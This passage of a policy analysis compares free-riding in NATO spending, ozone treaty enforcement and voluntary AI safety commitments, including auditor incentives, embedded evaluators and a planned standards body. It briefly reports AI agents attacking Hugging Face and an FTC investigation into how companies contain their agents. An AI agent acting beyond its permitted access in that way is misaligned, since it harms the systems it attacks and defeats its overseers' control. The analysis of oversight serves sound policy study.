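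Spain's refusal is hard to judge for the same reason. If Spain could supply the forces NATO asks of it for 2.1 percent of GDP, it would be contributing its share while missing the spending target. Comparing members' spending can't show whether Spain is supplying those forces.

### Why spending rose

Published figures alone did not raise spending. NATO has used a common definition of defence spending since 1963 and had a guideline of 2 percent of GDP from 2006, yet European and Canadian spending fell in 2012, 2013 and 2014.

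Russia's attacks on Ukraine fit the timing much better. Spending began to grow in the year after the annexation of Crimea and grew much faster after the full-scale invasion of 2022. CSIS calculates that European and Canadian spending rose by 33 percent in real terms from 2014 to 2022, or about 3.6 percent a year, and by 54 percent from 2022 to 2025, or about 15.5 percent a year. The countries closest to Russia increased their spending far more than most of the larger western economies. Every ally heard the American complaints and saw NATO's tables, so these can't easily explain why Lithuania raised its spending so much more than Spain.

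Donald Trump demanded more from allies throughout his first term, from 2017 to early 2021, and growth in their defence spending stayed between about 2 and 6 percent a year. The jump in 2024 came before he returned to office. But he probably did influence the new target of 5 percent of GDP. Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035* (2025) reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said the allies would never have agreed to it without Trump, although Rutte also had reason to flatter an American president.

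Trump's pressure may have worked because he seemed willing to leave NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large ally could hardly threaten to withdraw its protection, because it would lose so much itself. Trump has hinted at leaving, and in 2026 he wrote that the United States "needs nothing" from NATO, according to Middle East Online's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada’s defence spending* (2026). The threat is more believable from someone who appears to think the alliance is worth little, and more frightening while Russia is at war in Ukraine.

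The best-supported explanation is that fear of Russia drove most of the increase in defence spending, while American pressure raised the long-term target. Published spending figures helped slightly by showing which governments to press before a summit.

### Complaints after the figures improved

Twenty-eight allies met the old 2 percent guideline in 2025, but the complaints continued. Rutte said in June 2026 that the three that missed it fell short by a total of $800 million, according to TASR's *Rutte skritizoval štáty ktoré nedali vlani na obranu aspoň 2 % HDP* (2026). That is about 0.14 percent of the $571 billion that Europe and Canada spent. Yet Czech newspapers discussed whether allies would see their country as a free rider, and the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, criticised the Czech Republic by name. ABC News' *US envoy to NATO criticizes Czech Republic's 'disappointing'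 spending on defense* (2026) quotes him demanding that everyone reach 5 percent with "no excuses, no opt-outs."

The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, went further in June and made his country's "annual NATO dues" conditional on other members meeting their targets. If he meant the American share of NATO's common funds, the threat covered under $800 million, which is about 15 percent of the $5.2 billion total and less than a thousandth of American defence spending. He also announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which allies have more reason to take seriously.

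Babiš told the *Financial Times* that he was a "Trumpist" and that this ought to help him get lenient treatment, according to ČT24's *Rutte potvrdil, že Česko loni nesplnilo závazek dávat na obranu dvě procenta* (2026). Other European governments feared that Trump would attack them at the summit over their spending and also over their lack of support for the American-Israeli war with Iran, a complaint that no increase in defence spending would address.

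The spending figures seem to have changed whom critics blamed more than how much they complained. The figures settled some factual disputes and let Rutte show how small the Czech, Slovenian and Albanian shortfall was. But they also gave critics a short list of countries to blame, and the other countries got little relief from meeting the first target because a higher one had already replaced it. It is hard to say whether resentment would have been worse without the figures, since Americans complained long before the guideline existed.

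### A spending target for AI companies

Suppose an AI consortium asked each member to spend 2 percent of its revenue on safety. A company with $10 billion in revenue would owe $200 million. If it spent $150 million on work that its rivals would recognise as safety research, it could reach the target by counting another $50 million spent on spam filters and guards at its data centres. To prevent this, the consortium would need a written definition of safety spending, with examples of what doesn't count, and someone outside the company to recalculate the figure from its accounts after the year ended.

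Revenue would also distort the comparison more than GDP does. If a company's revenue doubled in a year while its safety spending stayed the same, that spending would fall from 2 percent of revenue to 1 percent. A start-up with a dangerous model and few customers could meet the target by spending almost nothing on safety.

Money is a better measure for a common fund, where a dollar from one member buys the same as a dollar from another. The members could negotiate in advance what percentage of any project's cost each would pay, as NATO's members did for their pipelines. For safety work inside each company, the consortium would also have to look at results, such as how well each model's safeguards withstand the same outside test. Measuring spending alone would penalize a company that found a cheaper way to make its model safe.

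The members may later need to raise the required share, since AI could become more dangerous, as Russia did. When they set the share, they should also set the date of the next review, so that a company that meets the share knows how long it can expect not to be asked for more.

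## Unequal duties and independent measurement under the ozone treaty

NATO relies mainly on its members to report their own spending. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also relies on government reports, but scientists can check the worldwide total by sampling the air. The main chemicals that damage the layer are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Because the ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, every country benefits when it is intact, including one that goes on making CFCs.

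### Later deadlines and a shared bill

According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the treaty in 1987 and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Richer countries had to stop using CFCs and some other chemicals years before developing countries did. The later dates in the table come from slides by Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman.

| Chemical | Deadline for richer countries | Deadline for developing countries |
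|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1995 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs, a replacement for CFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the ozone treaty gave developing countries easier limits at first but required them to reach the same end point as other countries. Its cuts were also permanent. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set no limits for developing countries, and its limits for other countries lasted only five years.

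Since 1990 the richer countries have also paid developing countries' compliance costs through the Multilateral Fund. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, or roughly $130 million a year. Their shares follow the scale that the United Nations uses to divide its own budget among its members, mainly according to national income. If the paying countries together covered 80 percent of the UN budget, one that covered 10 percent would owe an eighth of the Fund, or about $284 million of the $2.27 billion.

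The members used an existing scale, so they did not have to argue over what was fair. The scale also gave each rich country a figure that the others could hold it to. The Frontier Model Forum's members have no such figures, at least in public.

But Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that the payments shifted the temptation to free-ride without removing it. Rich countries had enough reason to cut their own emissions, but the difficulty now was getting them to pay for other countries' cuts. He thinks payments do almost nothing to solve that problem without credible enforcement.

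### Trade limits on non-members

The treaty bans members from trading with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out could keep making CFCs but would have fewer and fewer places to sell them.

Suppose 100 identical countries are each deciding whether to join the treaty. Joining costs a country 2 units more than it gains from its own cuts, and it benefits from the other countries' cuts either way, so without a trade ban it is always 2 units better off staying out. Now suppose a ban stops trade between members and non-members, and a country loses 0.1 units for each country it cannot trade with.

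| Other countries that have joined | Loss from staying out | Loss from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11.9 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 8.9 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 99 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

Once 60 countries have joined, every remaining country does better by joining too. Below 60, each country prefers to wait. If the Fund pays the 2 units, the tipping point drops to 50. The ban and the Fund therefore support each other, though both need a large enough initial group.

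Barrett says this turns the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. Supplying the public good is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a country inside the treaty can gain by breaking its promise.

By 2008 the members had never had to impose the trade ban. Barrett thinks the threat was credible because members would have gained by carrying it out. Without the ban, producers in non-member countries could have taken over members' customers when members closed their CFC factories. The treaty also limits consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can't comply by closing its own factories and importing the chemicals.

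Kyoto's main penalty was much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its own consent, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel the penalty. Barrett also thinks it would not be enough to penalise only countries that stay out, because a country could escape the penalty by joining and ignoring its target.

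The Montreal Protocol's members decide together how to respond when one of them misses a target. Possible measures include technical and financial help, formal cautions, and suspension of rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the controlled chemicals. As in Ostrom's long-lived commons, the response can start with mild measures. Help may also work better than a penalty for a poor country that lacks the equipment to switch chemicals. Members can use these measures only if they know that a country has missed a target.

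### Rising emissions of a banned chemical

CFC-11, used mainly in foam, accounts for a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the stratosphere. Governments reported almost no production from 2006, and the treaty banned production worldwide from 2010. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the leaks to shrink as less of it remained.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that average CFC-11 emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002 to 2012 to 67,000 in 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

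Scientists estimated global CFC-11 emissions from the gas's concentration in the air, because nobody can measure the emissions directly. Natural processes destroy about 1 part in 57.5 of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year. At a concentration of around 230 parts per trillion, that should remove about 4 parts per trillion a year. Between mid-2015 and mid-2017, the concentration fell by only 1 part per trillion a year, so new emissions must have replaced about 3 parts per trillion a year.

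Two other measurements suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from the northern hemisphere, and from Asia in particular. The gap in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50 percent. After 2012, CFC-11 levels at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii began to rise and fall with those of industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

Changes in high-altitude winds complicated the estimate, because they affect how quickly CFC-11 reaches the layer where it breaks down. Computer models of the atmosphere suggested that the true increase might be as little as half the first figure, or about 6,500 tonnes. But with emissions held constant, the models couldn't reproduce the growing gap between the hemispheres.

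Montzka and colleagues also considered innocent explanations. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but to explain the rise, demolition would have had to release the gas at twice the rate of 15 years earlier, and US emissions were falling even though much of the old foam was there. Factories can make CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals, but probably not in such quantities. That left unreported new production. The case for it rested on ruling out the alternatives, since no one had yet found a factory that could account for the rise.

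### Tracing the source to eastern China

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, narrowed the search for the source of the emissions. They used frequent readings from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where CFC-11 levels spike when polluted air passes over. They then modelled where the air had come from to estimate emissions in the regions upwind.

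Annual CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. This rise accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the worldwide increase, and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, were also higher than expected in eastern China, which suggests that factories there were making CFC-11 and not just using old stocks.

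The two stations detect emissions well only from an area with about 35 percent of China's population. No station was close enough to identify the source of the rest of the increase, which may have come from other parts of China or from other countries. China is the only country to which any of the increase has been clearly traced, partly because it is upwind of two good stations.

Air samples could not identify the industry either. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The treaty binds governments, but companies appear to have broken the rules, and a government can sign in good faith and still fail to find out what factories in its country are doing.

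### The response and the fall in emissions

China had begun inspecting factories in late 2018, before the regional study appeared. The inspectors found little CFC-11 production compared with the rise the scientists had measured. According to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties.

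Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in a year, give or take 6,000, to about 52,000 tonnes. This was close to their level before the increase. By early 2020 the concentration of CFC-11 was falling faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The correlation between CFC-11 and other industrial gases at Mauna Loa had also disappeared.

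Eastern China accounted for about 60 percent of the fall, give or take 30 percentage points. Other regions had apparently been cheating too, and stopped without anyone publicly identifying them.

CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, calls this the treaty's first known substantive violation and quotes Montzka as saying that the treaty appears to have passed a major test. The timing supports him, but production in eastern China seems to have started falling in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Inspections already under way or a change in the price of substitutes could explain some of the fall. Publicity very likely still had some effect, given how quickly emissions dropped after six years of unexplained excess.

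All of the illegal production may also not have ended. Montzka and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2019 were 2,000 to 24,000 tonnes above what they would have expected without new production, though some of that excess would be leakage from recently made foam. They estimate that factories secretly made an average of 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and most of it probably went into foam that will leak for decades. The damage to the ozone layer should be small if the fall in emissions lasts, since the extra chlorine would be less than 2.5 percent of the total from other gases.

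### What each layer of checking could show

| Source of information | What it showed | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' reports | Almost no production since 2006 | Production that companies hid |
| Stations far from industry, such as Mauna Loa | More CFC-11 was entering the air than the reports could explain | Which country it came from |
| Stations near the source, at Gosan and Hateruma | Eastern China produced roughly half of the increase | Who produced the rest, or which factories were responsible |
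| Reporters, campaigners and inspectors | The foam industry and some illegal plants | The total amount |

The reports were wrong but still useful, because the declared figure close to zero made the extra gas evidence of a broken promise and not only a scientific puzzle. Measurements from the distant stations then showed where it was worth building a more detailed case, which investigators on the ground could act on.

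The process was slow. Emissions rose after 2012, Montzka was asking about the uneven decline at conferences by 2016, and the first full paper came out in 2018. It took another year to identify eastern China as a source. Much of the delay came from ruling out changes in the wind and other innocent explanations, because a false accusation against a treaty member would also have done harm. A delay of five or six years would be long enough to make cooperation fail in the repeated game, unless the members were very patient. A denser network of stations would have shortened the delay, and the treaty's members responded by beginning to plan more measurements in important regions.

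### Favourable conditions

CFC-11 is unusually easy to police. It has no natural source, spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so a factory cannot hide its output indefinitely. Two independent networks were already measuring it for research and did not need permission from suspected emitters.

Other conditions also helped the treaty. Barrett notes that ozone loss harms every country and that replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths it would prevent. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and were also best placed to sell the substitutes, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that scientists largely agreed on the cause, and that for some influential countries the benefits were large enough to justify acting alone.

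AI safety has few of these advantages. Skipping safety work releases no gas that outsiders can measure. Outsiders can test a released model's safeguards without relying on the company's account, and they know immediately which company made it, whereas scientists took years to trace the source of the CFC-11 emissions. But they can't test models the company hasn't released. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, so unusual power use might show that a company had kept training during an agreed pause, but it wouldn't show whether the company was training carefully.

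The treaty's unequal deadlines would also be risky to copy for some kinds of safety work. They did limited harm to the ozone layer because the damage depends on the total amount of gas. Reported production of CFC-11 in developing countries peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year, about a seventh of the world's peak emissions in the late 1980s. Protection against misuse is only as strong as the weakest company's safeguards, so giving a small AI company ten extra years would leave everyone exposed for that time. If it can't afford adequate safeguards, it would be safer to keep the same deadline for every company and have the larger ones help pay, on a scale agreed in advance.

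## Outside auditors and a standards body for AI companies

Outsiders can't detect a skipped safety test from a distance, so checking an AI company requires someone with access to its models, records or staff. In the autumn of 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors as part of a White House accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work alongside their employees. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a body to set standards for such checks.

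### One accord with two names

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page agreement on frontier AI titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using the administration's preferred term for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives both names.

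The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Only four of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia and xAI signed without being members, while Amazon and Microsoft are members but did not sign. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
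2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law.

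The accord has no penalties. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it and that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" to have somebody get into these complex models, although the third layer depends on outsiders doing that.

AI Central argued that the accord required nothing new because every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. This may be too harsh, since a company that pays for an outside test of one model has not necessarily let anyone examine whether its controls work day to day. But the accord cannot have required much, since people with opposite views of the danger signed it. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called predictions of disaster "irresponsible", according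 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### Deadlines for December and January

The accord had no dates when it was signed. The White House added some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. CNA reported the details, and their wording differs from step to step.

| Step | Deadline | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
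| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Each company "will aim" to |

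Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting added "heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The deadlines let outsiders check each company individually, which the Frontier Model Forum's published totals do not. If five signatories have named an auditor by New Year's Day and one has not, outsiders will be able to see which one is late.

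The quality of the audits is much harder to judge. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract, regardless of what the contract lets the auditor examine. The auditor might read training logs and interview engineers, or might see only a folder of policies.

The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards they would presumably audit against. These are internal standards, so each company may write its own. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. One company's standard might require a full set of safety tests on every model its staff use, while another's might require them only before a public release. Both companies could pass their audits, even though the second had skipped most of the work the first did. Certification in the chemical industry had a similar weakness, because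 auditors checked whether a company followed its own procedures.

The task force could reduce this problem by comparing the six standards in January. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026) and must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). If the 120 days are counted from 4 October, when Trump announced the task force, the report is due on 1 February, the day after the last deadline. A report that listed which companies had met which deadlines would cost the government almost nothing and would at least embarrass those that were late.

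A signatory that misses every date faces no penalty under the accord, but it may face legal action outside it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so falsely claiming to have an independent auditor would carry some legal risk. The agency is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over how they contain their AI agents and what they disclose about them. OpenAI also faces a class-action lawsuit over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies will reduce the risks.

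### An auditor's reasons to be lenient

If a company picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor risks losing a client by being strict. Suppose one auditor works for all six signatories, each of which pays $5 million a year and would normally stay for five years. If the auditor fails one company and that company leaves, the auditor loses $25 million. If it passes the company and an accident later exposes the bad audit, all six clients leave and the auditor loses $150 million. At a 10 percent chance of that happening, the expected cost of leniency is $15 million, which is less than $25 million, so the auditor does better by passing the company.

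The size of the fee makes no difference to this comparison. If *n* is the number of clients and *p* is the chance of exposure, strictness pays only when

*p* × *n* > 1.

An auditor with six clients gains financially from failing one only if the chance of being exposed for wrongly passing it is above 17 percent. An auditor with one client never gains financially from failing it. The frontier AI industry is small, so auditors that work only for AI companies will have few clients to lose. An accounting firm with thousands of clients in other industries would have much more reason to protect its reputation, but fewer people who know how to examine an AI model.

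This calculation leaves out professional pride and the worry about risks that leads many people to evaluate AI models. It also leaves out the possibility that the other five companies would avoid an auditor that had just failed one of their competitors, which would make leniency more tempting.

The signatories could remove most of the auditors' conflict of interest by paying into a common fund that assigned each company an auditor for a fixed term. An auditor would then keep its income whatever it found, and a company could not choose a lenient one. The public deadlines require each company to hire an auditor but include no such fund.

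### Evaluators who stay

In his September essay on slowing AI development, Amodei asked companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" so that they could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This would be more intrusive than a periodic audit. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators.

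Much of what companies would want to know about a competitor happens in meetings and emails. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored its staff's worries about security months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing of models, and the testing was then done without adequate security checks. An evaluator working in the same office might have heard those worries at the time, but an auditor who came once a year and asked for the security policy might have missed them.

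Constant access lets evaluators examine more training runs, which makes them more likely to catch skipped checks. Suppose a company does 40 large training runs in a year and skips the promised checks on 4 of them. A visiting auditor who examines 8 runs at random has a 61 percent chance of picking at least one of the 4, while an embedded team that examines 30 at random has a 99.8 percent chance. Both figures assume that the evaluators have a complete list of runs. If the company leaves those 4 off the list, neither the auditor nor the team will find them by examining the listed runs. Evaluators therefore need some independent record, such as the computing centre's own logs of which chips were in use.

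Embedded evaluators could also find a breach sooner. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a six-month lag gave a firm a three-month lead. If an evaluator notices the breach within two weeks and tells the rival at once, the lead is at most one week.

The second condition, that the rival hears what the evaluator found, is easy to overlook. If an evaluator discovers a broken promise but may tell only the company's management, who presumably knew already, a competitor deciding whether to keep its own promise learns nothing. For rivals to cooperate, evaluators need permission to report their findings as much as they need access to the company.

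Companies have good reason to refuse a full public report, because evaluators with an employee's access will learn how they train their models. But the evaluators could publish a short statement on whether the company had kept each of its commitments, without explaining how its models work. They could also show their findings privately to the heads of the other companies, as the nuclear institute does. Neither arrangement would help much if the company could remove the evaluators before they reported or make them wait for its approval.

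Evaluators may also be less able to keep secrets than companies would like. AI Central reports that the FTC plans to compel executives to testify, including some from METR, which examined several of the recent incidents. A company that expects its evaluators to have to testify may be less candid with the next team it lets in. But companies will find it harder to ignore a finding that can reach a regulator. The nuclear institute accepted this trade-off and tells the federal regulator about serious problems at particular plants.

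Elon Musk proposed that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release. This is the only one of these ideas that would include China from the beginning. Competitors would look hard for flaws, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate what they found, since delaying another company's model would help them. A neutral team could repeat any test that led one company to object to another's release. But the American companies would still be giving Chinese competitors an early look at their best models, which would be hard to reconcile with the US government's policy of keeping those competitors behind.

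### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before the public can use them. Like Thomas, he modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates US brokers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

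The original report on this body, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, describes only a plan, with a launch hoped for by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) treats the name as tentative. At least one news aggregator has wrongly described the body as already launched.

The fullest public account of its intended tasks is Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would:

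- support outside organisations that test models before release
- set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- decide what qualifications independent auditors need.

The third task may be the most useful against free-riding. AI companies have made many promises so vague that no rival could show a breach. If the Authority defined a "pause" as no training above a stated amount of computing power for a stated number of days, an evaluator could determine whether a company had paused. A common definition would also stop two companies from making the same promise and meaning different things by it.

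The founders disagree about whether the Authority should test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models, but some members of the working group think it lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. A well-funded central laboratory would spare companies from each developing the same tests. But if the Authority both tested models and decided who else was qualified to test them, it would be judging its own competitors.

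The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the administration, and the White House told the companies to seek agreement within the industry first. Without the government, the Authority would lack the compulsory membership and federal supervision that give the brokers' regulator its strength. The reported plans do not specify what powers it would have over a company that fails a test. It might withhold a seal of approval, but that would matter only if large customers, insurers or government buyers insisted on one.

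The reports name three founding companies. They do not establish whether Meta would join, or whether the standards would cover developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Excluding these models would be an important gap because users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer can't recall it, so a test before release is the last chance to stop a dangerous one. If the Authority covers only companies that keep their models on their own computers, people who want to misuse AI will turn to the models it doesn't cover.

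Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, and says it would have to be substantial to pay for computing power and attract top experts. If three companies paid equal shares, one departure would remove a third of the budget, compared with about 8 percent if there were 12. An Authority with few members could protect itself by collecting several years' fees in advance, much as the Frontier Model Forum requires a three-year commitment.

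The same few experts also appear in several roles. Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, is reportedly a candidate for scientific adviser to the Authority. If she took the post while METR evaluated models, she would advise the body that decides whether METR is qualified. Another candidate, Paul Christiano, advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject unusually well, and excluding everyone with such ties might leave no competent candidates. The Authority could instead publish its advisers' ties and keep them out of decisions about their own organisations.

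### Free-riding that would stay hidden

The checks look at different things, and most of them tell rivals very little.

| Check | What it observes | Who learns the result | What a failing company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accord's external auditor | Whether internal controls work | The company and its board committee | Nothing under the accord |
| Embedded evaluators | Conduct, compared with the company's own commitments | Depends on the contract | Its reputation, if the evaluators can publish |
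| Standards Authority (planned) | Models before release, through outside testers, and incidents that companies report | Unclear | Unclear |
| Testing by rivals (proposed) | Behaviour of unreleased models | The rivals that run the tests | Its reputation, and perhaps time if it delays a release |
| FTC investigation | Records and testimony about past incidents | The agency, and later perhaps the courts | Possibly money, if the agency proves a violation |

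None of these checks measures what a company gives to the shared effort. Suppose two companies each find ten serious flaws that affect everyone's models. Both fix their own models, but only the first warns the others. An auditor who asks whether their internal controls work will give both the same result, although the second has benefited from ten warnings and sent none. An embedded evaluator with access to the security logs could see the difference, but would have reason to report it only if the company had promised to share its findings.

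Auditors would also miss copying. If one company spends $200 million developing a safeguard and publishes it, and another adopts it for $20 million, both models may do equally well in a pre-release test. This is good for the public, and it is part of the purpose of publishing. It becomes a problem only if the first company becomes unwilling to keep paying for such work. A record of who developed each safeguard would help more here than a stricter audit.

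Evaluators who check a company against its own commitments may reward free-riding, because a company that promises little can get a perfect score more easily than one that promises a great deal. Anthropic, for example, could no longer breach its pledge to pause once it dropped that pledge in February 2026. The remedy is to judge all companies by the same minimum standard and to publish the promises a company withdraws as well as those it breaks.

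An evaluator who can read training schedules can see whether a company is holding back development, but most other evaluators can't. The accord's auditor examines controls on models, and a company could have excellent controls while developing its next model as fast as possible. Other signatories could take advantage of Anthropic's postponement of its next training run without violating the accord.

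Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities. The accord requires someone to fix problems but lets the company decide what counts as fixed. Of these tools, telling rivals about failed checks would probably be the easiest to add.

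### The charge of writing rules for rivals

Smaller companies suspect that the leading ones want safety rules mainly to keep competitors out. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about federal rules they could not read, after the government had discussed frontier models with the major companies. In September, Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the largest American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them.

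AI Central accused the accord's signatories of describing controls they already had and then suggesting that these might later become law. If that happened, the signatories would comply from the first day, while everyone else paid to catch up. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has also described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors through compliance costs.

The cost would fall more heavily on smaller companies. If an internal team and an outside audit cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $100 million. The smaller company might have to give up a research project to pay for them.

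But the accord binds only the companies that signed it, and Gomez's company did not sign. Londono (2026) considers the voluntary approach largely a positive step, though it leaves questions open. That paper, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, was written for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation. Supporters of stricter rules can also point out that a small company's model may be as dangerous as a large one's.

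Both sides have a point, because rules can be too weak to change anything at the leading companies and still be expensive for a newcomer. This is most likely when a law requires particular committees and teams, as the accord's four layers do, because large companies already have them. If the law instead required a result, such as safeguards that withstand a common test, a small company could find a cheaper way to comply, and a large company with all the right committees but an unsafe model would be in violation.

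If the companies with the most revenue covered most of the test's cost, a small developer could take it for little or nothing and would have less reason to call the requirement a barrier. The Standards Authority could try this from its first year and give smaller companies and open-weight developers seats on the committee that writes the test. If the founders refused them seats, Gomez's accusation would be much harder to dismiss.
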